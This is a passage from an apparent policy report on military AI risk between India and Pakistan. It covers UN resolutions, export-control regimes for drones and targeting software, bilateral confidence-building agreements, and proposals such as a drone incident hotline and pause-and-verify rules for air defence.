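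India's older proposals might do more to limit the damage from faulty software. Since 1998 it has sponsored an annual resolution called "Reducing nuclear danger", which calls on nuclear states to take weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions. If warheads are in storage, as most Indian and Pakistani ones still are, people may have hours after a false alarm to find the error before a launch is possible.

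### Military AI in general

The broadest UN resolutions deal with all military uses of AI, including software that ranks targets or advises planners. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2024. It adopted a second a year later by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. India voted for it but abstained on two paragraphs because of human rights law, according to its UN mission's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025). Pakistan is again not on the UN's lists of opponents and abstainers, so it either supported the text or did not vote.

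The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one. Its delegate argued that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" that imposed central control on the technology and on American forces, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution called only for informal exchanges in Geneva at which states could discuss a report by the Secretary-General, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as the UN's first on military AI.

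The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first meeting of their kind under the UN, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Governments, campaigners and researchers took part. India promoted its framework for evaluating trustworthy AI. The participants had no mandate to negotiate rules, so the exchanges could help governments understand each other's concerns but could not settle disputes between them.

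Some governments have tried to move faster outside the UN, through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, South Korea the second in September 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. About 60 states, including Pakistan but not India or China, endorsed the Seoul summit's voluntary Blueprint for Action. The blueprint uses the same broad wording on human control of nuclear decisions as Britain and France, so Pakistan had accepted that wording a year before it abstained at the UN.

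Support for the summits has since fallen. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in Spain signed its declaration, and China and the United States did not. A voluntary declaration is easier to write than a treaty because nobody has to prove compliance, but this also means an Indian planner would learn little about Pakistani drones from Pakistan's signature on one.

### Systems and situations that the rules would miss

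The table applies the three UN tracks to systems and events from India and Pakistan. "General terms" means states have discussed the subject without accepting specific duties.

| System or event | CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Resolution on nuclear command | Resolutions on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy attacking a radar by itself | Covered | Not covered | General terms |
| Harop attacking on an operator's order | Probably not covered | Not covered | General terms |
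| ECAS ranking targets for an officer | Not covered | Not covered | General terms |
| Air-defence network, if it fires by itself | Covered | Not covered | General terms |
| Software searching for mobile missile launchers | Not covered | Not covered | General terms |
| Language model advising nuclear planners | Not covered | Covered if part of nuclear command | General terms |
| Accidental BrahMos launch of 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

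The largest gap in the rules concerns decision-support systems. An army could take a weapon out of the autonomous category by adding a button for an officer to press before each attack. If the officer had only a few seconds for each target, the button would change the weapon's legal category but add little human judgement.

States could close part of this gap by requiring that the person approving an attack have enough time and independent evidence to check the target. But an air-defence crew has far less time than the planners of an air strike, so negotiators would need separate standards for different missions. India objected in 2024 to widening the talks beyond autonomous weapons, and would probably object to including software like ECAS.

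Verification is difficult even for weapons that the CCW talks cover. An inspector can count missile launchers but cannot tell by looking at a Harop whether its crew plans to approve each attack, and a software update could quickly change how the munition behaves. Pakistani investigators who found a Harop on 8 May 2025 could tell from the wreckage which model it was, but not whether an operator in India had ordered the dive or the munition had homed in on the radar by itself.

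A record of each operator's commands could help if the weapon's control station stored it in a form nobody could alter. India would be reluctant to show such records to Pakistan because they would reveal where its ground stations were and how well its radio links had withstood jamming. A neutral body might examine them in confidence, but the CCW has no inspectors and the new mandate does not create any. National rules would also be hard to check from outside, which gives each side a reason to assume the other has switched its drones to their most autonomous setting.

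These rules would not cover most of the dangerous moments between India and Pakistan, even if both countries obeyed them. When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in 2022, the worst failure was its silence over the next two days, and no UN text on AI would have required India to use the hotline. People also appear to have chosen the targets on 10 May 2025, including the air base beside Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, but Pakistani officers could not infer India's intent from the fact that humans controlled the attack.

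Resolution 80/23 calls for confidence-building measures in regional forums, but South Asia has no working forum on nuclear risk in which to agree on them. In November 2026 the First Committee backed a Pakistani resolution on regional arms control by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. The vote cannot make India negotiate with Pakistan about which bases are off limits or what each should tell the other after a machine error.

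## Export controls on drones, missiles and targeting software

Governments can also restrain military technology by refusing to export it. India and Pakistan both fly foreign-made drones, and three arrangements guide the countries that sell them: the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty. Diplomats wrote all three mainly for hardware that a customs officer can inspect, so they are poorly suited to controlling files that contain trained AI models. None of them gives an outside body the power to stop a sale.

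### The missile regime

The MTCR is a voluntary agreement that seven countries made in 1987 and 35 now follow. It is meant to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the founders set its two thresholds at 500 kg, which they took as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead, and 300 km, which they took as the shortest useful range for a strategic strike.

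A missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km falls into Category I, along with its major subsystems and the factories that make it. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set a "strong presumption to deny" such exports and rule out selling the factories. Category II, which members have more freedom to sell, includes missiles and drones that can fly 300 km with a lighter load, as well as many components and materials. Crewed aircraft are exempt.

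The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines a drone's range as the farthest it can fly one way at its most economical speed, even if its operator would lose radio contact long before that. Governments must also consider whether a buyer could fit a heavier warhead by reducing the drone's fuel.

Members decide by consensus who may join and what goes on the list. They do not vote on sales, and no member can veto another's exports.

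### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Its 42 members agree to license exports of everything on two lists. The Munitions List has 22 entries, including missiles, military aircraft and drones, while the dual-use list covers goods such as computers, sensors and navigation equipment. According to the Arrangement, each member decides alone whether to approve a sale, but must report every six months on the arms it has transferred to non-members.

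The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the only one of the three that is legally binding. A party must refuse to export weapons if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. In other cases, it must assess the risks of the export, including the risk to peace and security, and refuse if they are overriding. An exporter that is a party has these duties even if the buyer has not joined. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counts 118 parties. Asia has a quarter of the world's states but only 9 per cent of the parties.

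| Country | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member since 2016 | Member | Not signed |
| Pakistan | Not a member | Not a member | Not signed |
| China | Not a member; says it follows the guidelines | Not a member | Party since 2020 |
| Israel | Not a member; has pledged to apply matching controls | Not a member | Signed, not ratified |
| Turkey | Member since 1997 | Founding member | Signed, not ratified |

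China applied to join the MTCR in 2004. Members turned it down because Chinese companies were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea. Israel's defence ministry publishes the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2021) on its export-control website, which suggests that Israel uses the lists without being a member.

### A Harop sold to India

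The Harop, the Israeli loitering munition that India used in May 2025, almost certainly has a range above the MTCR's 300 km threshold, as the MTCR defines range. Its advertised range is 200 km, but that is also the range of its radio link, a limit that governments are meant to ignore under the MTCR's annex. The Harop can fly for six hours, so it could cover 300 km at an average of 50 km/h, far below its top speed.

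The Harop carries a 16 kg warhead and is too small to lift 500 kg, however little fuel it carries. It therefore falls under Category II of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which has no general presumption against a sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List also covers it, but Israel is not a Wassenaar member and has not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty. Israel alone decided whether to sell the Harop to India, although a country that supplied controlled parts could have withheld them. No binding international rule required Israel to consider what might happen if India used Harops to attack the radars of a nuclear-armed neighbour.

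### An armed drone sold to Pakistan

Khan's commentary for APLN lists the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Chinese CH-4 among the drones Pakistan has used. The TB2's manufacturer advertises a payload of about 150 kg, and published figures for the CH-4 give about 345 kg. Both can fly far more than 300 km one way, so they fall into Category II. The CH-4 is the closer case, because a reviewer would have to check whether it could lift 500 kg with less fuel.

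The larger Turkish Akinci, reportedly also in Pakistan's fleet, has an advertised payload of about 1,500 kg, which puts it well inside Category I. Turkey is an MTCR member, so it should approve such a sale only rarely, and only after Pakistan's government has given binding assurances about how it will use the drone. But Turkey decides for itself which sales qualify. India is also a member and can complain to the others, but it cannot block the sale.

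China has the stricter legal duty because, as a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, it must weigh the risk to peace before it exports armed drones. But China makes that assessment itself, and if it finds no overriding risk, India has little means of contesting the finding because it has not joined the treaty.

### A target-recognition model sent as a file

A company could train a model to find missile launchers in drone video and email it to a customer in India or Pakistan. The model might consist of 50 million numbers at two bytes each, which makes a 100-megabyte file. An ordinary office connection can send that in about eight seconds.

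The MTCR's thresholds for range and payload can't be applied to software itself, so the annex covers software mainly through the missile or drone it runs on. For example, it covers software that coordinates several subsystems of a drone with a range of 300 km. A program that steered such a drone towards launchers it recognised might therefore be covered, but one that only drew boxes on an analyst's screen would not.

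The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) includes equipment for target acquisition, recognition and data fusion that is "specially designed" for military use, as well as related software. A Turkish company would therefore probably need a licence to export the launcher-finding program. The Arms Trade Treaty covers weapons, ammunition and parts, but probably not a program sold by itself.

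| Sale | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop, Israel to India | Category II | Listed, but Israel is not a member | Does not bind Israel | Israel |
| TB2, Turkey to Pakistan | Category II | Listed; Turkey must report the sale | Does not bind Turkey | Turkey |
| Akinci, Turkey to Pakistan | Category I | Listed; Turkey must report the sale | Does not bind Turkey | Turkey, which should normally refuse |
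| CH-4, China to Pakistan | Category II, if China applies the guidelines | Listed, but China is not a member | Binds China | China |
| Target-recognition model | Covered only if it helps to run a listed missile or drone | Probably listed if made for military use | Probably not covered | The exporter's government, if it learns of the sale |

### How software escapes the lists

The easiest way around the Munitions List is to start with a civilian product. A program that counts lorries in satellite images for an insurance company is not specially designed for military use. An army can buy it and retrain it on a few thousand labelled pictures of missile launchers. The retraining happens in the buyer's country, so there is no second export to license.

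The MTCR's rule for unlisted goods does little to control targeting software. Governments must require a licence for any item, listed or not, once they have told the exporter that it may be meant for a system that delivers weapons of mass destruction. This would cover software that guided a nuclear missile, but probably not software that found an opponent's nuclear missiles, which Pakistan fears more, because that software does not help deliver such weapons.

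Export controls restrict open-weight models even less. Their developers publish the trained numbers, called weights, for anyone to download. The MTCR annex exempts general-purpose software that is "in the public domain", even if it is copyrighted, and Wassenaar has a similar general note on software. Governments have little choice, since they cannot use licensing to recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

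A supplier can also help without sending any software. It can run the model on its own computers to analyse the customer's images and send back coordinates, or it can sell satellite pictures. India bought American satellite pictures to plan its attacks in 2025, and it accuses China of giving Pakistan live information during the fighting, which Pakistan denies. The MTCR annex counts consulting and training as technical assistance only when they concern an item on its list.

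### The American change of September 2025

In 2020 the United States began to loosen the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on drones by deciding to treat some Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 it said it would also review drone sales as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The motive was partly commercial. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) quotes an American official as saying the policy would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

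The United States did not ask the other 34 members to amend the shared text, which would have required consensus. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), published two months later, still cited the March 2024 annex.

The change probably makes little direct difference to India, which had already agreed in 2024 to buy 31 American MQ-9B drones. It matters more as a precedent. If a Reaper is comparable to an F-16, Turkey can say the same of its Akinci, and American officials will find it harder to object when Turkey exports one to Pakistan. The comparison has some merit, because a slow propeller drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon against working air defences. But it doesn't address the concern that governments approve drone strikes more readily than raids by crewed aircraft.

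### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14. Chinese companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the final list was ready.

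According to ChinaTalk's reading, a large model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model passed any of three thresholds. The first is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October. The second is two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which four Chinese models had passed. The third is a global top-ten ranking on measures such as performance, safety or use.

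A target-recognition model would be far too small to meet the first two thresholds. An older but still useful type of image classifier is typically trained on 1.2 million images, each processed 90 times, at 25 billion operations per image. The total is 2.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and China's threshold is about 37 million times higher. The third threshold could in principle cover a small specialised model, because a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough. However, the rankings come from public evaluations, and an arms company has no reason to enter a model that finds missile launchers in one.

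The draft has wide exemptions, including one for technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that open-source exports would get simplified procedures such as automatic licensing. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), using one through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. A Pakistani analyst could therefore send drone pictures to a model running in China and receive the answers without anyone needing an export licence.

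China has proposed a ban on exporting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) designed for sensitive settings such as national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. On its face, the ban would stop a Chinese company from selling Pakistan an agent that plans air defence. But China licenses arms exports under separate regulations, so the ban may not cover software built into a Chinese weapon. The commerce ministry said the ban was partly meant to prevent misuse, and the published summaries do not mention South Asia.

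### Pakistan's complaint and India's

Pakistan argues that export controls favour India. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned three companies and the state body that develops Pakistan's ballistic missiles. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the decision biased and accused Washington of double standards for waiving licensing rules on advanced military technology for other countries.

The history of the MTCR gives this complaint some support. American policy requires new members to give up missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, unless they are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India is not one of the five, yet it joined in 2016 and kept its Agni missiles. Washington had made smaller exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea. India also gained practical benefits. Russia was already a member when it developed the BrahMos with India, and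 the first version had a range of 290 km, just under the threshold. After India joined, the two countries extended the range to more than 400 km.

Wassenaar's reporting rule also favours India. Turkey must tell the other members, including India, when it sells armed drones to Pakistan. A member that sells weapons to India does not have to report the sale, because India is also a member, and Pakistan would not see the reports anyway.

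Supporters of India's membership reply that India earned it. India promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines in 2008, eight years before it joined, whereas a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This is a fair argument for trusting India as an exporter, but it does not address Pakistan's concern about what India imports, since the regime was supposed to discourage the spread of missiles as well as their resale.

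India complains that suppliers arm Pakistan. Business Today reported that in October 2026 the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Singh Bedi urged "all responsible suppliers to exercise the highest degree of vigilance". Bedi named no country, but China was a key contributor to Pakistan's missile programme and made the fighters and missiles that Pakistan used in May 2025.

India could press this case more strongly if it joined the Arms Trade Treaty, the one arrangement that legally binds China, but it abstained on the UN's annual resolution about the treaty in November 2025. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) said that India's own export controls already met the treaty's aims and cited its Wassenaar membership. GCSP's *The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) and Asia's major power defiance* (2019) says Asian states are also reluctant to join because they fear limits on weapons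 they want to import, and because some object that the treaty does not directly prohibit transfers to armed groups. The fear of import limits is a weak reason to stay out, because a party must apply the same test to every buyer, whether or not that buyer has joined.

### Could controls on AI work?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) shows that export controls can slow a weapons programme. The Arms Control Association credits the regime with helping to end a joint missile project by Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. Yet India and Pakistan both went on to deploy missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 km. Suppliers have many chances to block a missile programme, because a country without its own industry must import rocket motors, special steels and machine tools. They have fewer chances to block targeting software, because far fewer of its components come from abroad.

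Export controls on computer chips, like the American restrictions that already keep the most advanced ones from China, might slow work on the largest language models but would hardly affect a program that recognises launchers. The image classifier above needs so little computing that one modern graphics processor, doing 100 trillion useful operations a second, could train it in about seven and a half hours.

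Training data is scarcer, and much of it is local. ECAS, the Indian army's signals-analysis software, was trained on India's own recordings, so no foreign supplier could have blocked the project by refusing to sell that data.

Controls on sensors and aircraft have a better chance of working than controls on targeting software. The software depends on recent images and signals, and the satellites, radars and long-range drones that collect them are expensive and have few makers. Wassenaar members still update this part of their lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions new wording on cameras and imaging sensors, but nothing on AI. However, India is building its own satellites, so such controls would probably restrict Pakistan more and deepen its sense of unfairness.

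Governments could also license AI by its use instead of its size or design. A company would need permission to supply any model, civilian or military, if it knew that the customer meant to use it to search for nuclear forces. This would extend the MTCR's existing rule on unlisted goods, and it might deter large companies with reputations to protect. Other suppliers could avoid the requirement by not asking how the customer planned to use the model. New rules would also need consensus among the members of each regime, and Wassenaar's members include both Russia and Ukraine. The EU has started to act without such consensus, and its 2025 control list covers some technologies on which the existing regimes could not agree, according to the University of Liège (2025).

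Stricter controls on software could make a weapon more dangerous by blocking updates after its sale. The MTCR annex lets an exporter correct faults without a new licence, provided that the corrections do not improve the product's performance. Retraining a target-recognition program to mistake fewer fuel lorries for missile launchers improves its performance, so this exemption would not cover it. If the supplier's government refused a licence for the update, the buyer would probably keep using the less accurate version.

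## India–Pakistan risk-reduction agreements and proposals to extend them to AI

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, are meant to help India and Pakistan understand what the other is doing during a crisis. Export controls affect what the two countries can buy but do not provide this information. India and Pakistan signed their main confidence-building agreements between 1988 and 2007, before India set up its task force on military AI in 2018.

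### What the existing agreements cover

In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack Against Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (1988), as published by FAS, bans "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" reactors, enrichment plants, stores of radioactive material and similar sites. Each side must send the other the coordinates of its sites every 1 January. The ban doesn't specify any weapon, so its wording covers a drone strike or cyberattack that damages a reactor as well as a bombing. But it does not protect a command headquarters, which holds no nuclear material. A warhead store might qualify, though neither government is likely to tell the other where its warheads are stored. ThePrint points out that neither side can check whether the other's list is complete.

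Two agreements followed in April 1991. One requires notice of large military exercises and troop movements near the border, so a trial of 20 drones would probably be too small to require it. The other, the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (PA-X), bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 km of the other country's airspace, or within 5 km if they fly from one of eight listed bases. If an aircraft enters that airspace by mistake, its air force must investigate promptly and report the result to the other side.

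The airspace agreement does not mention drones. Its definition of combat aircraft includes reconnaissance planes, which might cover a large surveillance drone, but a loitering munition fits none of the listed types. *Legal Implications of India's Military UAV Operations over Pakistan* (2025), published by the Pakistani think tank IPRI, relies instead on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, arguing that India breached it by flying drones over Lahore, Rawalpindi and Karachi. That convention gives the two air forces no quick way to clear up an incident.

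Even crewed flights have led to disputes that the 1991 agreement could not settle. In August 1999 Indian jets shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft. India said the aircraft had flown 10 km into Indian airspace, while Pakistan said it had never left Pakistani airspace, according to SME's *India says Pakistan violated airspace accord*. Each air force investigates its own violations, and no neutral body compares the two sets of radar tracks.

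The 2005 agreement on missile tests is more precise. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a government to give at least three days' notice of a five-day launch window. The launch site must be at least 40 km from the border or the line of control in Kashmir, and the planned impact area at least 75 km away. But the agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. On the day the two countries signed it, India tested two air-defence missiles that it did not cover, Dawn reported. The agreement also does not cover drones, cruise missiles such as India's BrahMos and Pakistan's Babur, or a software update that enables an existing missile to recognise a mobile launcher.

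The most recent agreement, the 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (Indian Ministry of External Affairs), requires each side to tell the other immediately about an accident with a nuclear weapon that could cause fallout or start a nuclear war. Each side must also try to prevent the other from misreading its response to the accident. The agreement probably does not cover a conventional missile launched by mistake or a false alarm raised by an air-defence program.

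The 2007 agreement may no longer be in force. It lasts five years at a time and continues only if both sides agree. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022 in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), but neither government appears to have announced another. If they did not extend it again, it expired about two weeks before India's accidental missile launch in March 2022.

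### What still worked during and after May 2025

| Measure | Main gap for AI | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear installations, 1988 | Command centres and missile launchers | Exchange of lists on 1 January 2026 |
| Notice of exercises, 1991 | Small trials of drones | No recent evidence either way |
| Airspace rules, 1991 | Drones not mentioned | Crewed aircraft apparently stayed on their own side in May 2025; drones did not |
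| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | Cruise missiles, drones and software | Pakistani complaint in 2026 about submarine-launched missiles |
| Notice of nuclear accidents, 2007 | False alarms and conventional missiles | Extended to 2022; no later extension announced |
| Army hotline | No duty to answer | Weekly calls, as of July 2026 |

The 1988 agreement has the best record. *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites* reports that the two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear sites for the 35th consecutive time in January 2026, eight months after the fighting. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study based on declassified documents and interviews, finds that both governments have complied consistently in peace and conflict. The explosion near Pakistan's Kirana Hills in May 2025 does not clearly contradict this, because India denies that it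 aimed at the hills and the agreement bans only attacks "aimed at" a nuclear site.

Evidence for the other written agreements is thinner. Clary's review for the Stimson Center found no sign that crewed aircraft crossed the border in May 2025, but he attributes this to respect for the other side's air defences. Arab News reported that Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command authority, complained in 2026 that India gives no notice of missile tests from submarines. The 2005 agreement includes missiles "land or sea launched", but India could argue that a missile fired from under water is not surface-to-surface. Jamil's reported complaint covered only submarine missiles, which may mean that notices of land-based tests continue.

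The army hotline links the officers who run each army's operations. NDTV's *India, Pak Top Military Officers Spoke Hours Before Ceasefire Announcement* reports that they spoke at 3.35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May 2025, and The Independent reports that it was their first direct conversation since the fighting began. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had asked for a call after its first strikes and that Pakistan answered on 10 May, according to Arab News' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations*. The Express Tribune quotes him as saying that Pakistan did so only after "the response and retribution". So although the hotline was working, Pakistan chose to wait more than three days, until it had retaliated, before talking.

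The two sides also disagree about who asked for the ceasefire. India's operations chief, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that his Pakistani counterpart had called to propose it. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denies this and credits American and Saudi mediation in its *Statement by the Spokesperson regarding claims in Indian media*. This dispute makes a future call harder, because a general who calls first may seem to be giving in.

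The next call, due at noon on 12 May, was about five hours late because Pakistan wanted to discuss matters beyond the military's remit, according to The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025). The operations chiefs have since begun speaking weekly, and their call is the only channel left, according to *Pak-India dialogue?*, a July 2026 opinion article in Dawn. If so, the foreign secretaries' hotline, which the 2007 agreement names as one of the two main links for reporting an accident, is not in regular use.

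### Five proposals for AI

Four of the five main AI proposals appear in Khan's commentary for APLN, which argues that India and Pakistan can lower the risk without a sweeping arms control agreement. The fifth, advance notice of autonomous systems, builds on a suggestion in a 2020 SIPRI book.

#### A joint statement on nuclear launch

Khan proposes that both governments publicly reaffirm that people will control nuclear launches and not delegate them to autonomous systems. They could issue identical statements on the same day without meeting. Checking compliance would require access to the software and procedures of each command system, which neither side would allow.

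The statement could still correct a dangerous misreading. In Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), the Pakistani researcher Saima Sial describes Pakistan's Strategic Command and Control Support System as "fully automated". Topychkanov adds that outsiders cannot tell how much AI it contains. "Fully automated" probably means that computers handle reports and orders, but an Indian planner could take it to mean automatic launch.

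India might object that its 2003 doctrine already reserves launch decisions for political leaders. Pakistan would probably resist any wording that required it to explain how human control works, since it abstained on UN resolution 80/23 partly because nuclear states differ in what they disclose. A short sentence about launch decisions would avoid both problems but would not cover the warning software that informs those decisions.

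#### A channel for drone incidents

Khan's second proposal is a hotline for drones that cross the border, with agreed procedures for working out who sent them. After an incident, each side would tell the other which systems it had used and what its software had misidentified. An article in South Asian Voices also calls for a dedicated channel for AI matters and a system for reporting incidents. The two countries could base the reporting system on the 1991 airspace agreement, which already requires each air force to investigate violations and report back.

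Either side could easily see whether the other answered. Checking the answer would be harder, though photographs of debris and serial numbers would help. Pakistan denied sending drones on the first nights of the 2025 fighting, so India would expect more denials and might see the channel as a way for Pakistan to disown attacks by militants. Pakistan would have similar doubts about India. Both would also hesitate to reveal what their radars had detected or which drones had fooled them.

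Routine use of the channel could make each side's answers more credible. The two sides could start with the drones that smugglers often fly across the border. After a hundred such reports, each would have some idea of how honest the other's officers were. Regular calls would also carry less stigma than a sudden call during a crisis.

#### "Pause-and-verify" rules for air defence

Under Khan's third proposal, each military would adopt an internal rule for automated air defences. During an ambiguous alert, the crew would need a second confirmation before the system could attack new kinds of target. For example, a battery already firing at armed drones could continue, but it could not begin firing at all slow aircraft until somebody had checked.

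How long the pause can last depends on the incoming weapon. In 30 seconds, a Harop loitering munition at top speed flies about 3.5 km, while a BrahMos cruise missile flies about 25 km. A 30-second check is reasonable for a slow drone but could use up all the time available against a low-flying cruise missile.

Neither side could verify that the other had such a rule or that its crews followed it. Military officers in both countries would object that an enemy who knew the length of the pause could plan an attack around it. The two governments could therefore announce the rule but keep its details secret. The rule would also be worth adopting even if the other country did not, because it would help prevent crews from shooting down their own aircraft.

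#### Cyber restraint near nuclear command

Khan also suggests an informal understanding that neither side will launch cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command and control. Hackers could comply only if they knew which networks to avoid. The 1988 agreement solves this problem for reactors with lists of coordinates, but an enemy could use a list of command links to choose targets.

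Compliance would be hard to judge because a hacker who breaks in to spy may use the same methods as one who plans to cut communications. In Topychkanov's book, the Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda adds that a militant group could carry out a cyberattack that the victim blames on the other state. One of India's networks serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and Pakistan would be reluctant to give up attacks on it because it helps direct Indian aircraft. The two sides might more easily promise not to corrupt warning data or block launch-control messages, which would protect those functions without identifying whole networks.

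#### Notice of autonomous systems

Topychkanov suggests that states could help verify a future ban on autonomous weapons by announcing deployments and limiting them to agreed locations. India and Pakistan could start by giving each other advance notice of tests, as they do under the 2005 missile agreement. The 1991 airspace agreement already requires notice of "special air activity" close to the border, which could include a trial of autonomous drones.

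Radar can detect a ballistic missile's flight, but it can't show whether a pilot or software is steering a drone. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as autonomous, which diplomats have failed to do in more than a decade of talks. They could avoid that argument by requiring notice of flights based on features that radar can detect, such as ten or more drones flying together within 50 km of the border. India would probably object that these notices would reveal its plans while China gave no notices of its own. Pakistan might accept giving notice of flights near the border but would worry about revealing how few systems it had.

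#### Binding or informal?

Meegoda argues that confidence-building measures should be legally binding, because India and Pakistan can avoid carrying out promises that are only political. The record only partly supports this. The binding agreement of 1988 has lasted, but the one on nuclear accidents may have lapsed, and India has kept the binding treaty on sharing the Indus rivers suspended since April 2025. Yet the weekly army call has become routine without a treaty. *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), published by the Indian army think tank CLAWS, describes the nuclear measures as the most successful. They may have lasted because each side wants its own reactors protected, and because exchanging a list once a year takes almost no effort.

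### An hour after an unexplained drone strike

Suppose a small drone explodes on a Pakistani air-defence radar 30 km from the border at two in the morning. Ten days earlier, militants killed civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, and both armies are on alert. India and the Pakistani Taliban have both used drones against Pakistan, so either could be responsible. The table assumes all five measures are in place.

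| Minute | What happens | Measure that could help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The radar goes dark | None |
| 2 | The air-defence network detects two slow aircraft and proposes attacking every slow track in the area | Pause-and-verify: a second check shows that one is a Pakistani army drone |
| 6 | The other aircraft is still over India, flying parallel to the border | Notice of tests: an Indian notice lists a drone trial there that night |
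| 10 | A Pakistani officer asks whether India launched the attack | Drone channel: the question goes straight to an officer who can find out |
| 25 | A headquarters in Rawalpindi loses its main communications link | Cyber restraint: a weak reason to suspect an ordinary fault |
| 40 | Searchers find a commercial motor in the debris | Drone channel: Pakistan sends India the photographs and serial number |
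| 60 | Pakistan's leaders meet to decide on a response | Joint statement: some assurance that Indian software will not start a nuclear attack |

Pause-and-verify matters most in the first ten minutes, because Pakistani crews could otherwise shoot at an aircraft over India and give India a reason to fire back. It requires no help from New Delhi at that point, so it would work even if nobody there answered the phone. Pakistan would also already have the test notice.

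From minute 10 onwards, much depends on whether Pakistan believes India. If India replies at minute 20 that it has launched no armed drones, Pakistani officers can check their other radars for a second wave. Finding none would support India's answer. By minute 40 the motor would show that the drone contained a commercial part, but not who had flown it.

The same measures would do little if India had ordered the strike. An Indian officer could lie or refuse to answer, and a false denial at minute 20 would leave Pakistan less time to prepare. Pakistan could also ignore India's calls while it planned retaliation, as it did in 2025. The drone channel is therefore most useful after an accident or an attack by an armed group, when both governments want the truth known. A missile strike would leave much less time, and the missile might hit before the first reply arrived.

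### Why talks stall

Pakistan has called for regional arms control for decades, and India consistently rejects it. Most recently, in November 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 180–2 for a Pakistani resolution on the subject, with only India and Israel opposed. ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) quotes the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi, who said the resolution wrongly assumed that security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". Bedi also called preserving a regional balance unrealistic, and noted that a UN commission had already agreed guidelines on related subjects in 1993, 1999 and 2017.

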